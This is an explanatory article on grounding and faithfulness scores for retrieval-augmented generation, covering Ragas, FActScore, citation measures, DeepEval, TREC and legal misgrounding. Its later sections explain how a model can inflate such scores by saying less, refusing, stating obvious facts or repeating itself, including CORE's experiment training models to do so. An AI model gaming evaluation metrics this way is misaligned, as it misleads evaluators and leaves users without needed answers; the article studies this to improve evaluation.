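# Whether grounding scores miss irrelevant, badly organised and unhelpful answers

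## What grounding scores measure

A grounding score measures how far the statements in a language model's answer follow from a given set of sources, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Other names for such scores include faithfulness, groundedness, attribution and factual precision. Though the details differ, most scoring methods break the answer into short statements, check each one against the sources, and report the share that the sources support.

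Grounding scores developed around retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own writes from what it learned in training, and its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. In a RAG system, a search component first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. AI summaries in search engines work this way, as do many tools for reading medical or legal texts. The model can still make claims the documents don't support, so a reader who relies on the answer needs to know whether it follows from them.

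An answer can also be right without being grounded. At the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches and checked the AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of the results page. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that the share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91% between October 2025 and February 2026. Among the accurate answers, the share not fully supported by their linked pages rose from 37% to 56% over the same months. When the links don't support a correct answer, the reader has to start the research again. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Oumi's checker was also an AI system that can make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

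### Checking an answer claim by claim

Any such check needs a definition of support. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The source may imply the statement without stating it. Their example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it doesn't give his age. The statement must also make sense by itself, so "He was 25 years old" must be rewritten to name Harrison and the album before anyone can check it.

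Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators for one yes-or-no verdict on the whole output, so a single unsupported detail failed everything. Most later scores split the answer first. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a software framework for evaluating RAG systems, handed the splitting and the checking to a language model:

1. The model receives the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements, here called claims.
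2. The model receives the source passages and the list of claims. For each claim it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, Yes or No, on whether the passages support it.
3. The software divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

In symbols, with S for the set of claims and V for the claims that passed:

F = |V| / |S|

Es and colleagues tested the score on pairs of answers to 50 questions about recent events. In 95% of the pairs, the answer with the higher score was the one human annotators chose. ChatGPT wrote one answer in each pair from the relevant Wikipedia page and the other without it, which made the two easier to tell apart than answers in most real cases. The formula is also used well beyond that software. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same ratio, though the OECD does not vet or endorse its entries.

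Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, applied the idea to biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the source. They chose very small units, which they call atomic facts, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For an answer y with a list of atomic facts A, and a knowledge source C, the score is:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

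A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals are excluded. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a given fact is beyond reasonable dispute, every fact has equal weight, and the parts of the source neither conflict nor overlap. Equal weighting has the largest consequences outside biography, because an error about a drug dose lowers the score only as much as an error about the colour of the tablet. The score also measures only precision, so omissions don't lower it.

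Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, although which variant was best depended on the model being tested. The automatic version was less reliable on individual facts than on averages, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This makes it less reliable for identifying which sentence of an answer to distrust.

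### Scores for citations

Many systems attach references to their sentences, and the test of support then applies to each pair of sentence and source. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for this case. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support:

citation recall = (statements fully supported by their citations) / (statements that need checking)

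Nearly every statement about the outside world needs checking under their rules, including the obvious ones. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

citation precision = (T_full + T_partial) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_full is the number that support their whole statement. T_partial is the number that support only part of a statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. For example, a sentence on the benefits of cycling might cite one page for heart health and another for cholesterol. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count. A system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

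Human annotators applied these definitions to four commercial search assistants in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the assistants' sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures with a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. A sentence's recall is 1 if it follows from all its cited passages joined together, and 0 otherwise. A citation's precision is 0 if the sentence has a recall of 0, or if the cited passage does not support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without that passage. Otherwise it is 1. The automatic verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement was lower for precision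 because the classifier cannot detect partial support.

Current practice is to give partial credit. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme of the US standards institute NIST, runs a yearly contest for RAG systems. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, assign 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is the total support score divided by the number of citations, (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences, (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. To save labour, assessors check only the first document each sentence cites.

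### Support and the absence of contradiction

All the scores so far require the source to support a claim. Some widely used software applies a weaker test. The documentation of DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a metric in an open-source testing package, defines a truthful claim as one that does not contradict any fact in the retrieved text. The score is the number of truthful claims divided by the total number of claims. This has the same form as the Ragas ratio, but it treats claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts differently. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation of a port to another programming language, states that the judge marks each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, and that unverifiable claims count as faithful.

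*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) shows how much the two definitions can differ. Bal and Puhan put 250 biomedical questions to GPT-4o-mini with each of five retrieval methods and once with no documents, then scored the answers with DeepEval. Mean faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval, and 0.978 without documents, the highest in the experiment. On a separate measure of whether the answer addressed the question, the no-document answers scored 0.287, against 0.658 to 0.701 with retrieval.

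Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 an artefact. It follows from the score's definition, because a claim fails only if it contradicts the context, and an empty context can't contradict anything. (The missing 0.022 is presumably noise from the judge, which was again GPT-4o-mini.) A score that required claims to be supported by the context would have been near zero for these answers. The same effect occurs less visibly whenever retrieval returns too little, because a source with less information can contradict fewer claims.

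Users can easily miss the difference between supported claims and claims that are merely not contradicted. Bal and Puhan define faithfulness as support for every claim when describing their method, and explain it as the absence of contradiction only in their results section. The DeepEval page defines faithfulness as non-contradiction, but its FAQ describes a score that rewards only supported claims. DeepEval has an optional setting, off by default, that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful. It also has a newer mode in which a specialised model directly assesses both support and contradiction, giving support double weight. Readers therefore cannot tell much from a published faithfulness score without knowing which rule and settings produced it.

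### Four answers about one leaflet

An invented example shows what affects the ratio. A patient asks whether she can take a painkiller with warfarin, a blood thinner, and if so, how often and up to what daily limit. The source is the painkiller's leaflet, which contains the three facts a good answer needs: patients on warfarin may take the painkiller, the dose is one tablet every eight hours, and the limit is three tablets a day.

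Answer A contains the three needed facts and the tablet strength, all of which are in the leaflet. It also claims that patients on warfarin need no extra blood tests, which is not in the leaflet. Answer B gives three correct facts about storage and manufacture. Answer C is a single sentence saying that the leaflet covers dosage and interactions. Answer D makes twenty claims from the leaflet, with the three needed facts scattered among the storage advice, the ingredients and the manufacturer's address.

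| Answer | Needed facts present | Supported claims | Score if claims need support | Score if claims need only avoid contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The stricter rule ranks the answer most likely to be useful to the patient last, below two that tell her nothing she asked about. The looser rule scores all four answers equally and doesn't penalise the remark about blood tests.

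### Why the ratio cannot register relevance, coverage or order

The result does not depend on a badly chosen example. It follows from three premises.

1. A grounding score depends only on the claims in the answer and on the source.
2. Relevance depends on the question. Coverage depends on what a good answer would need, including things the answer leaves out. Structure depends on the sequence and emphasis of the claims.
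3. None of these can be recovered from a count of supported claims and a count of all claims.

So two answers with the same counts get the same score, however much they differ in relevance, coverage or structure. Answer D would still score 1.00 if its sentences were shuffled, or if its three needed facts were deleted, since the count would then be 17 out of 17. Padding can also raise a score. If answer A gained five accurate facts about storage, its score would rise from 4/5 to 9/10, although the patient would have more to read and the remark about blood tests would still be there.

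The automatic scores don't use the question to judge an answer. Ragas shows its model the question while the model splits the answer into statements, but not to decide whether each statement is supported or to calculate the score. The human version of FActScore is an exception. Its annotators could label a fact irrelevant to the prompt, and the published scores count irrelevant facts in the total, which lowers the score. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", and the rest were refusals. Leaving out the irrelevant facts would have raised its score from 71.5% to about 85%. The automatic version can't label a fact irrelevant, because its model answers only True or False for each one.

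Gao and colleagues found that copied text can get near-perfect citation scores even when it omits most of the required answers. On a benchmark of ambiguous factual questions, they used the top-ranked search passage, unchanged, as the answer and cited that passage as its source. Citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, compared with a recall of 73.6% for ChatGPT. The copied passage contained 35.1% of the required short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT, and scored 20.8 for fluency against ChatGPT's 66.6. When they kept only the passage's first two sentences, fluency rose to 67.2 and both citation scores were still 98.7%, but the text contained only 18.9% of the required answers.

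Human judges who are asked only about support can also give full marks to an unhelpful sentence. One TREC question asked about the societal impact of sport, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side". Upadhyay and colleagues include an example of a sentence, labelled as fully supported, which says that the societal impact of sport encompasses those four things. The label is correct, but the sentence only repeats the question.

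The argument is only about what can change a grounding score. Only measurement can show whether grounding and the other qualities tend to rise together in practice, as they might if better documents improved all of them.

### The case for a narrow score

Many designers of these scores left the other qualities out on purpose. Rashkin and colleagues say they do not evaluate qualities such as relevance and non-redundancy because they wanted attribution "disentangled from other desirable generation qualities". Min and colleagues exclude fluency, coherence and relevance from FActScore. Es and colleagues pair faithfulness with a separate score for whether the answer addresses the question. At TREC, assessors judge support in one exercise and the completeness of the answer in another.

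It makes engineering sense to score support separately from relevance, because a combined score could fall if either one did, and the developer would not know what to repair. A low faithfulness score points to the step where the model writes the answer, while other measurements detect failures to find the right documents. On this view, it is not a flaw that grounding scores leave out relevance.

In the leaflet example, the stricter score is right to mark answer A down for its unsupported remark about blood tests, which may well be the most dangerous fault in the four answers. Answer A looks complete, so the patient can't tell that the remark has no source. If it is wrong, she may skip the monitoring that keeps warfarin patients safe. With answer B or C, she would see at once that her question hadn't been answered and ask again or call a pharmacist, and answer D would only waste her time.

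Even so, the score penalises A by the wrong amount and for the wrong reason. Because of equal weighting, an invented remark about the colour of the tablet would also have produced 0.80. The defence also works only for people who read the score as a diagnosis of one fault. If they use it to rank whole answers or systems, B and C come out ahead of A, and they can't tell from the score that anything is wrong. Bal and Puhan conclude from their own table that faithfulness alone is an unreliable signal of quality and should be used alongside answer relevancy. The diagnostic defence seems to support the same conclusion, since it justifies computing a narrow score but not reporting one by itself.

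A grounding scorer that works well on one dataset can do little better than chance on another, which weakens the case for using it as a diagnostic. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers, from plain word overlap to models trained to check facts. The main test used 1,610 human judgments, drawn from four datasets, of whether the cited evidence supports a sentence in a generated answer. They measured each scorer by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a supported item above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No scorer stayed close to the best on all four datasets. One inference model led on a set of short claims with 0.90 but fell to 0.53 on a set of long answers, where BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, reached 0.91. Length alone does not explain the drop, because the same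 inference model came first on another set of long answers.

When the scorer with the best average on three datasets was applied to the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.172 lower than that of the best choice. The safest single scorer to use throughout was MiniCheck, a purpose-built checker, which averaged 0.044 below the best choice. A prompted language model judge avoided the collapses and scored between 0.73 and 0.92, but it was about a hundred times more expensive and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. Ding and colleagues advise checking any scorer against human labels from the dataset on which it will run. Their evidence is in English and concerns single items, and they did not test whether a poor choice of scorer would change the ranking of complete RAG systems.

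## Supported statements that do not answer the question

Relevance is how far an answer's content bears on the question asked. A fully supported answer can still be irrelevant. The model may drift, writing about something else in a source that contains what the reader needs, as answer B did with the leaflet's storage advice. The search step may fetch off-topic documents, which the model then copies faithfully. Or the source may be on topic but not apply, like a leaflet for a different strength of the same painkiller. Developers can fix drift in the writing step and off-topic retrieval in the search step. A source that doesn't apply is harder to deal with, because someone has to know why it doesn't.

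Off-topic retrieval is common, at least in medicine. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, asked 18 medical experts to evaluate a RAG system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. The system retrieved 16 passages per question, and the experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages at all. The models still cited irrelevant passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 per question, compared with 1.8 relevant ones.

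GPT-4o's statements were true almost as often when they cited irrelevant passages (95.2%) as when they cited relevant ones (97.1%), so a fact-checker would hardly have noticed the difference. The gap was wider for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, at 85.5% against 93.8%. These figures measure whether statements were true, not whether the cited passages supported them, and the relevance test was strict enough to count useful background as irrelevant. The problem could be partly fixed. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and also rewrote the search queries, Llama's accuracy on two hard exam benchmarks rose by up to 12.0 and 8.2 points over the same model without retrieval, and GPT-4o's rose by up to 3.4 and 6.6.

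Long answers leave more room for irrelevant material. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools, includes six deep research agents, which read many web pages and write a report. The share of relevant statements in their reports ranged from 12.4% to 87.5%, and five of the six were below 50%. These percentages alone don't show whether the search or the writing was at fault.

### Four search engines in 2023

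Liu and colleagues' audit of commercial search assistants is the best-known evidence that better-cited answers can seem less helpful. They put 1,450 queries to each of four systems in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, fresh questions from Reddit, debate topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Before checking a response's citations, annotators rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was helpful and informative. A system's perceived utility is the average of these ratings.

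| Search engine | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) | Perceived utility (1 to 5) | Overlap with cited text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 58.7 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 68.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 67.6 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 11.1 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Across the four systems, the correlation between citation precision and perceived utility was -0.96. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest utility rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest utility rating.

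Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. Copying raises citation precision, as it did when Gao and colleagues used unchanged search passages as answers. But a copied sentence may have little to do with the question, which lowers utility. One All Souls question asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Conventional search results for it dealt with biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements about that from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer did not address the evolution of society. The last column of the table fits this explanation. It gives BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, and Bing Chat's sentences were by far the closest to their sources.

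### What four data points can show

The published correlation is easy to check. With x for precision and y for utility, the means are 74.45 and 4.50, and

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = −3.766 / √(353.29 × 0.044) = −0.955

The correlation is calculated correctly, but from only four data points. A standard significance test gives p = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of correlations compatible with the data, runs from almost −1 to +0.07. Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to −0.78. The two systems in the middle, perplexity.ai and NeevaAI, go against the trend, because perplexity.ai scored better on both measures.

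The correlation between citation recall and utility is −0.53 across all four systems, but +0.96 without YouChat, which cited very little. Someone who looked only at recall in the other three systems would conclude that better-supported answers are more helpful.

The four systems also differ little in utility, with scores from 4.34 to 4.62, so annotators found even the lowest-rated one helpful on the whole. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them, so its averages cover a different set of questions. Liu and colleagues warn that this makes direct comparison difficult, although they found no sign that declining more often led to better scores.

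More seriously, raters judged how helpful an answer seemed before anyone had checked it. An answer with invented details can seem more helpful than a cautious one, so the correlation might arise because unsupported statements impress readers, even without any copying. Liu and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that systems which depart from their sources may be freer to produce text that appears relevant. Four averages can't show which of the two explanations is right.

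Direct evidence that copying explains the pattern is also limited. The correlation between BLEU and citation precision is 0.80 across the four systems, but −0.41 without Bing Chat. Perplexity.ai copied least and had the second-highest precision. The cooperation example shows that copying can produce a well-cited irrelevant answer, but not how much of the pattern copying explains.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) later tested the idea more directly by varying how closely answers followed their sources. Human raters compared answers ranging from extracted snippets to free rewriting by GPT-4. Between the snippets and the free rewriting, perceived utility rose by more than 200%, while citation coverage, the study's counterpart of citation recall, fell by more than half. The snippets often contained irrelevant information or were in an unsuitable style. This supports the copying explanation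 much better than a comparison of four products that differed in many other ways.

The same experiment also suggests that the trade-off is not fixed. Raters found Google's Gemini, as deployed at the time, about as fluent and useful as an intermediate group of answers that stayed within what the sources entail, but Gemini's citation coverage was more than 80% lower. Its answers could therefore have been better supported without becoming less useful.

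### Sources that do not apply

In law, a document can be authentic, on topic and accurately quoted but still be the wrong one to rely on, because a later court has overruled it or it comes from another jurisdiction. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4, and graded the answers by hand. They call an otherwise correct answer "misgrounded" if it gives citations for its key propositions but misinterprets a source or cites one that doesn't apply.

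Magesh and colleagues point out that their usage differs from that of computer science, where an answer is grounded if it adheres to the documents provided, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. If the search step returns a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it faithfully, a computer scientist would call the answer grounded, but they would call it misgrounded.

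Their category therefore includes some faults that a grounding score can detect. One of their invented examples cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the constitutional right to same-sex marriage. Any competent checker would reject that citation because the case doesn't support the claim. It would accept a real ruling that supports the claim but has no force where the lawyer practises.

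In a trial run before the main test, LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real ruling that still stood, but relied on that ruling's description of an older case that the Court had since overruled. A checker that compared the answer with the linked ruling would probably have found support for it. Under the study's rules, this answer counts as incorrect rather than "misgrounded", which applies only to correct answers. In the main test, the same tool answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by describing and citing a case about deadlines in tax court.

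Inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The study defines a hallucinated answer as one that is incorrect or misgrounded. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, so inapplicable authority affected roughly 6% to 8% of all questions. A grounding score would probably miss fewer errors than that, because some of these answers also misreported their sources. The companies don't disclose how their tools work, so the researchers had to infer causes from the lists of retrieved documents. The results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

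Magesh and colleagues concede that groundedness may be a matter of degree, since an overruled case can still help a lawyer start her research. It would be much less useful to a member of the public who wants to know what the law is. For both readers, the checker needs to compare the answer with the cited text and also know what later courts did and which court has authority over the matter. The cited document may not contain that information.

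### Guessing the question from the answer

The most widely copied automatic measure of relevance comes from the same paper as the Ragas faithfulness score. Es and colleagues reasoned that if an answer is relevant, a reader who sees only the answer should be able to guess the question. Their answer relevance score works as follows:

1. A language model receives the answer, without the question or the sources, and writes several questions that the answer could be responding to.
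2. An embedding model converts each of these questions, and the user's real question, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the real question and each generated one. Identical texts get 1, and texts with nothing in common get a much lower value.
4. It averages the results.

With q for the real question, qᵢ for the generated ones and n for their number:

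AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Given answer B, a model would generate questions about how to store the painkiller and who makes it. These concern the same medicine as the patient's question but have nothing to do with warfarin or doses. B should therefore score below answer A, as it ought to on a relevance measure, whereas the stricter grounding score ranked B above A.

Answer C, which only names the leaflet's topics (dosage and interactions), is a harder case. A model might well infer that someone had asked about those topics, which is close to the patient's real question. C could then score above B, and perhaps not far below A, although it tells her nothing. Repeating a question is the surest way to make it easy to guess, so the TREC sentence that only restated the question about sport would probably score close to the maximum.

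The measure can also give a low score to an answer that does address the question. "Yes, one tablet every eight hours, up to three a day" is a complete reply to the patient, but it doesn't mention warfarin, so the generated questions can't either, and the score falls. The measure also ignores truth by design. An answer that allowed the painkiller and one that forbade it would lead to much the same generated questions.

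Es and colleagues compared the score with human choices between pairs of answers. It agreed with the annotators in 78% of cases, compared with 52% when ChatGPT graded each answer out of ten and 40% when ChatGPT picked the better of the two. The figure for faithfulness was 95%, and they attribute the gap mostly to how subtle the differences between the answers were. They made the weaker answer in each pair by telling ChatGPT to answer the question incompletely, so the test showed whether the score detects omissions but barely tested it on answers that stray from the subject.

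A more recent comparison has the same gap for a different reason. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four of the Ragas measures for the programming language R and checked them against two human annotators, using 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The annotators rated each answer's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers rounded the software's scores to the nearest of these. Exact agreement was 90% for the textbook, 80% for the policy brief and about 82% for *Alice*.

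Nearly all the answers were good, so a program that gave every answer full marks would have matched the annotators more often than the software did on all three texts. Rehman and colleagues nevertheless describe the software's agreement with the annotators as strong. The annotators gave every answer about the textbook and the policy brief full marks, so the only disagreements there were over nine relevant answers, out of 60, that the software marked down, one of them to zero. For *Alice*, the annotators found a few weaker answers, but these were not the ones the software rated lower. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 0 means none, was −0.066 for *Alice*. It was 0 for the other two texts, but that follows automatically when one side gives every item the same rating.

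The study shows that the measure seldom gives good answers low scores, but it provides almost no evidence on how the measure scores bad ones. Rehman and colleagues chose only questions that the documents could answer, partly because the software gives zero to any reply it classes as noncommittal, such as "I don't know". This rule penalises evasive answers, but also replies that correctly say the sources don't contain the answer.

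A better test would include answers with known faults. Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) did this in *GroUSE*, using 144 small test cases built around seven ways a grounded answer can fail. They found that existing automated frameworks often missed important failures, even with GPT-4 as the judge.

Evaluators can also ask a model judge to grade relevance itself. *RAGtifier* (2025), a report on an entry to the LiveRAG competition for RAG systems, contains a grading prompt that defines relevance as the portion of the response that directly addresses the question. A correct answer gets 2 points if it has no irrelevant information and 1 if it has some. The judge grades faithfulness on a separate scale. Unlike the guessed-question method, this prompt gives the judge the real question, a reference answer and the sources. The result depends on how well the judge applies the definition.

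Despite its faults, answer relevance does seem to measure something other than grounding. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) applied the Ragas faithfulness and answer relevance scores to answers about studying abroad. Gemini models came first on faithfulness and Claude models on relevance. An open-source model ranked high on relevance but last on faithfulness, because it often added plausible requirements that weren't in the reference documents. Daitx and Amar, who work for ApplyBoard, a company that advises such students, note that overall performance was broadly similar across models. The rankings come from automatic scores, so they don't show which answers students would have found more relevant.

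### Counting only relevant passages

A grounding score compares the answer with the sources, and answer relevance compares the answer with the question. Neither checks whether the sources suit the question. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that does. Its professional annotators labelled over 35,000 retrieved passages for 2,366 questions, marking 26.6% of the passages as irrelevant and 7.8% as outdated.

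In the ordinary version of the score, a model judge, GPT-4o, checks each sentence of an answer against the retrieved passages. An answer passes only if every sentence that needs support has it, and the score is the percentage of answers that pass. The relevance-aware version repeats the check with only the passages that annotators marked as relevant. The full relevance-aware factuality score (RAF) also requires that the judge, using a human-written answer for comparison, find no major problem in how the answer addresses the request.

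| Model | Supported by any passages (%) | Supported by relevant passages (%) | Supported by relevant passages and addresses the request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.1 | 67.8 | 59.4 |
| Nova Pro | 74.5 | 68.3 | 60.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5 | 51.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 56.2 | 52.9 |

All eleven models tested scored between 5 and 17 points lower when irrelevant passages no longer counted as support. Some loss is unavoidable, because a smaller set of sources can support fewer sentences, so the changes in rank are more informative. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Nova Pro by more than six points on the ordinary score but was level with it on the stricter one, while GPT-4o overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the apparent lead in grounding had come from faithful use of irrelevant passages. Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that most of the models behaved like summarisers of whatever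 they received.

The results also depended heavily on the search step. Nova Pro's RAF was 43.9% when fewer than a third of the passages were relevant, and 75.3% when more than two thirds were. For 427 questions the passages were too poor to support an answer, so the right response was to decline. GPT-4o declined most often, in 31.1% of cases. A refusal counts as a success on these questions, whereas the Ragas-style relevance score would have given it zero.

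Under this score, an answer fails if even one sentence draws on an irrelevant passage, so the percentages don't show how much irrelevant material the answers contained. GPT-4o was the only judge, and Sorodoc and colleagues warn that it may favour GPT models. The annotation cost $9.65 per question, about $23,000 in all, and a system in daily use has no such labels. A developer could instead ask a language model to pick out the relevant text. Es and colleagues tried this with a measure called context relevance, the share of retrieved sentences that a model selects as crucial to the question. It agreed with human annotators in 70% of comparisons, the lowest rate among their three measures, and the model did worst on long documents.

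Even with perfect labels, the check against relevant passages would miss drift, because the labels apply to whole passages. The painkiller leaflet is relevant to the patient's question, so answers B and C would both pass. Only RAF's added condition, that the answer address the request, could exclude them.

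## Accurate answers that say too little

An answer can stick to the question and its sources but still leave out most of what the reader needs. Coverage is the share of the needed information that an answer gives. Answer C, the one-sentence description of the leaflet, had zero coverage and a perfect grounding score. A score based on the share of supported claims misses such gaps and even tends to reward them, because a model that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

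### How saying less raises the score

Suppose a model could make several claims in reply to a question. Put them in order from safest to riskiest, and let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on be the probabilities that the source supports them. If the model states only the k safest claims, its expected score is:

expected score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Each added claim is at most as likely to be supported as the ones before it, so the expected score falls or stays level as k grows. The expected number of supported claims, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ, still rises. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, an answer that states only the first claim has an expected score of 0.99. An answer that states all five has an expected score of 0.87, but contains more than four supported claims on average.

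Real biographies follow this pattern. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were much less accurate than facts near the start, for all three systems they tested. They suggest that the facts mentioned first, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. Cutting a biography short would therefore usually raise its score. Declining to write about obscure people should also raise a system's score, because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests.

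Min and colleagues note that FActScore considers precision but not recall, so a model that refuses too often or produces fewer facts may score higher even though nobody wants that behaviour. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England. It correctly says that she was queen from 1553, that her place in the succession came into doubt when her father annulled his marriage, and that her half-brother Edward became king in 1547, but it ends without explaining how she regained her place and came to the throne. They add that the boundary between precision and recall errors can blur, since a biography that leaves this out arguably hasn't answered the request.

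To address this, the FActScore paper also reports how often each model refused and how many facts it gave per answer. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, both had automatic FActScores of about 40%, but Alpaca gave 17 facts per biography and Vicuna gave 46. A reader would therefore get roughly 7 supported facts from Alpaca and 18 from Vicuna. But a count of facts doesn't measure whether anyone needed them, and a model can easily increase the count.

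### Obvious and repeated claims

An answer can easily score well by stating what is true of almost everybody or by repeating itself. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score. Repetition works because the splitter extracts claims one sentence at a time and never compares claims from different sentences.

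Core is a filter that sits between the splitting and the checking:

1. The user, or a language model, writes a list of statements that hold for nearly any subject in the field. For biographies, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous.
2. A classifier estimates how probable each claim in the answer is, given that list. Improbable claims are more informative and get more weight.
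3. An inference model finds every pair of claims in which one follows from the other.
4. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight that contains no such pair. Most of the claims it picks must also follow from the sentence they came from, because splitters sometimes introduce errors.
5. The usual scorer checks only the claims in that set.

With H for the list of obvious statements, the weight of a claim c is:

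w(c) = −log P(c | H)

A claim with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.05 (using natural logarithms), and a claim with a probability of 0.02 gets 3.9. The filter discards claims that follow directly from the obvious statements. It also stops one fact from counting several times. From a sentence about Michael Collins, a splitter might extract that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. Core keeps only the most specific of these.

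Jiang and colleagues tested the filter by training Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to write deliberately bad biographies.

| Text | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2 | 0.7 |
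| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4 | 5.4 |

On the ordinary score, GPT-2 stating the obvious beat Mistral writing normally by 28 points. With Core, GPT-2's obvious statements scored almost zero. Repeating facts didn't help GPT-2 even on the ordinary score, presumably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

Filler can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of the supported facts, and appended sentences from the models they had trained. With enough filler, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

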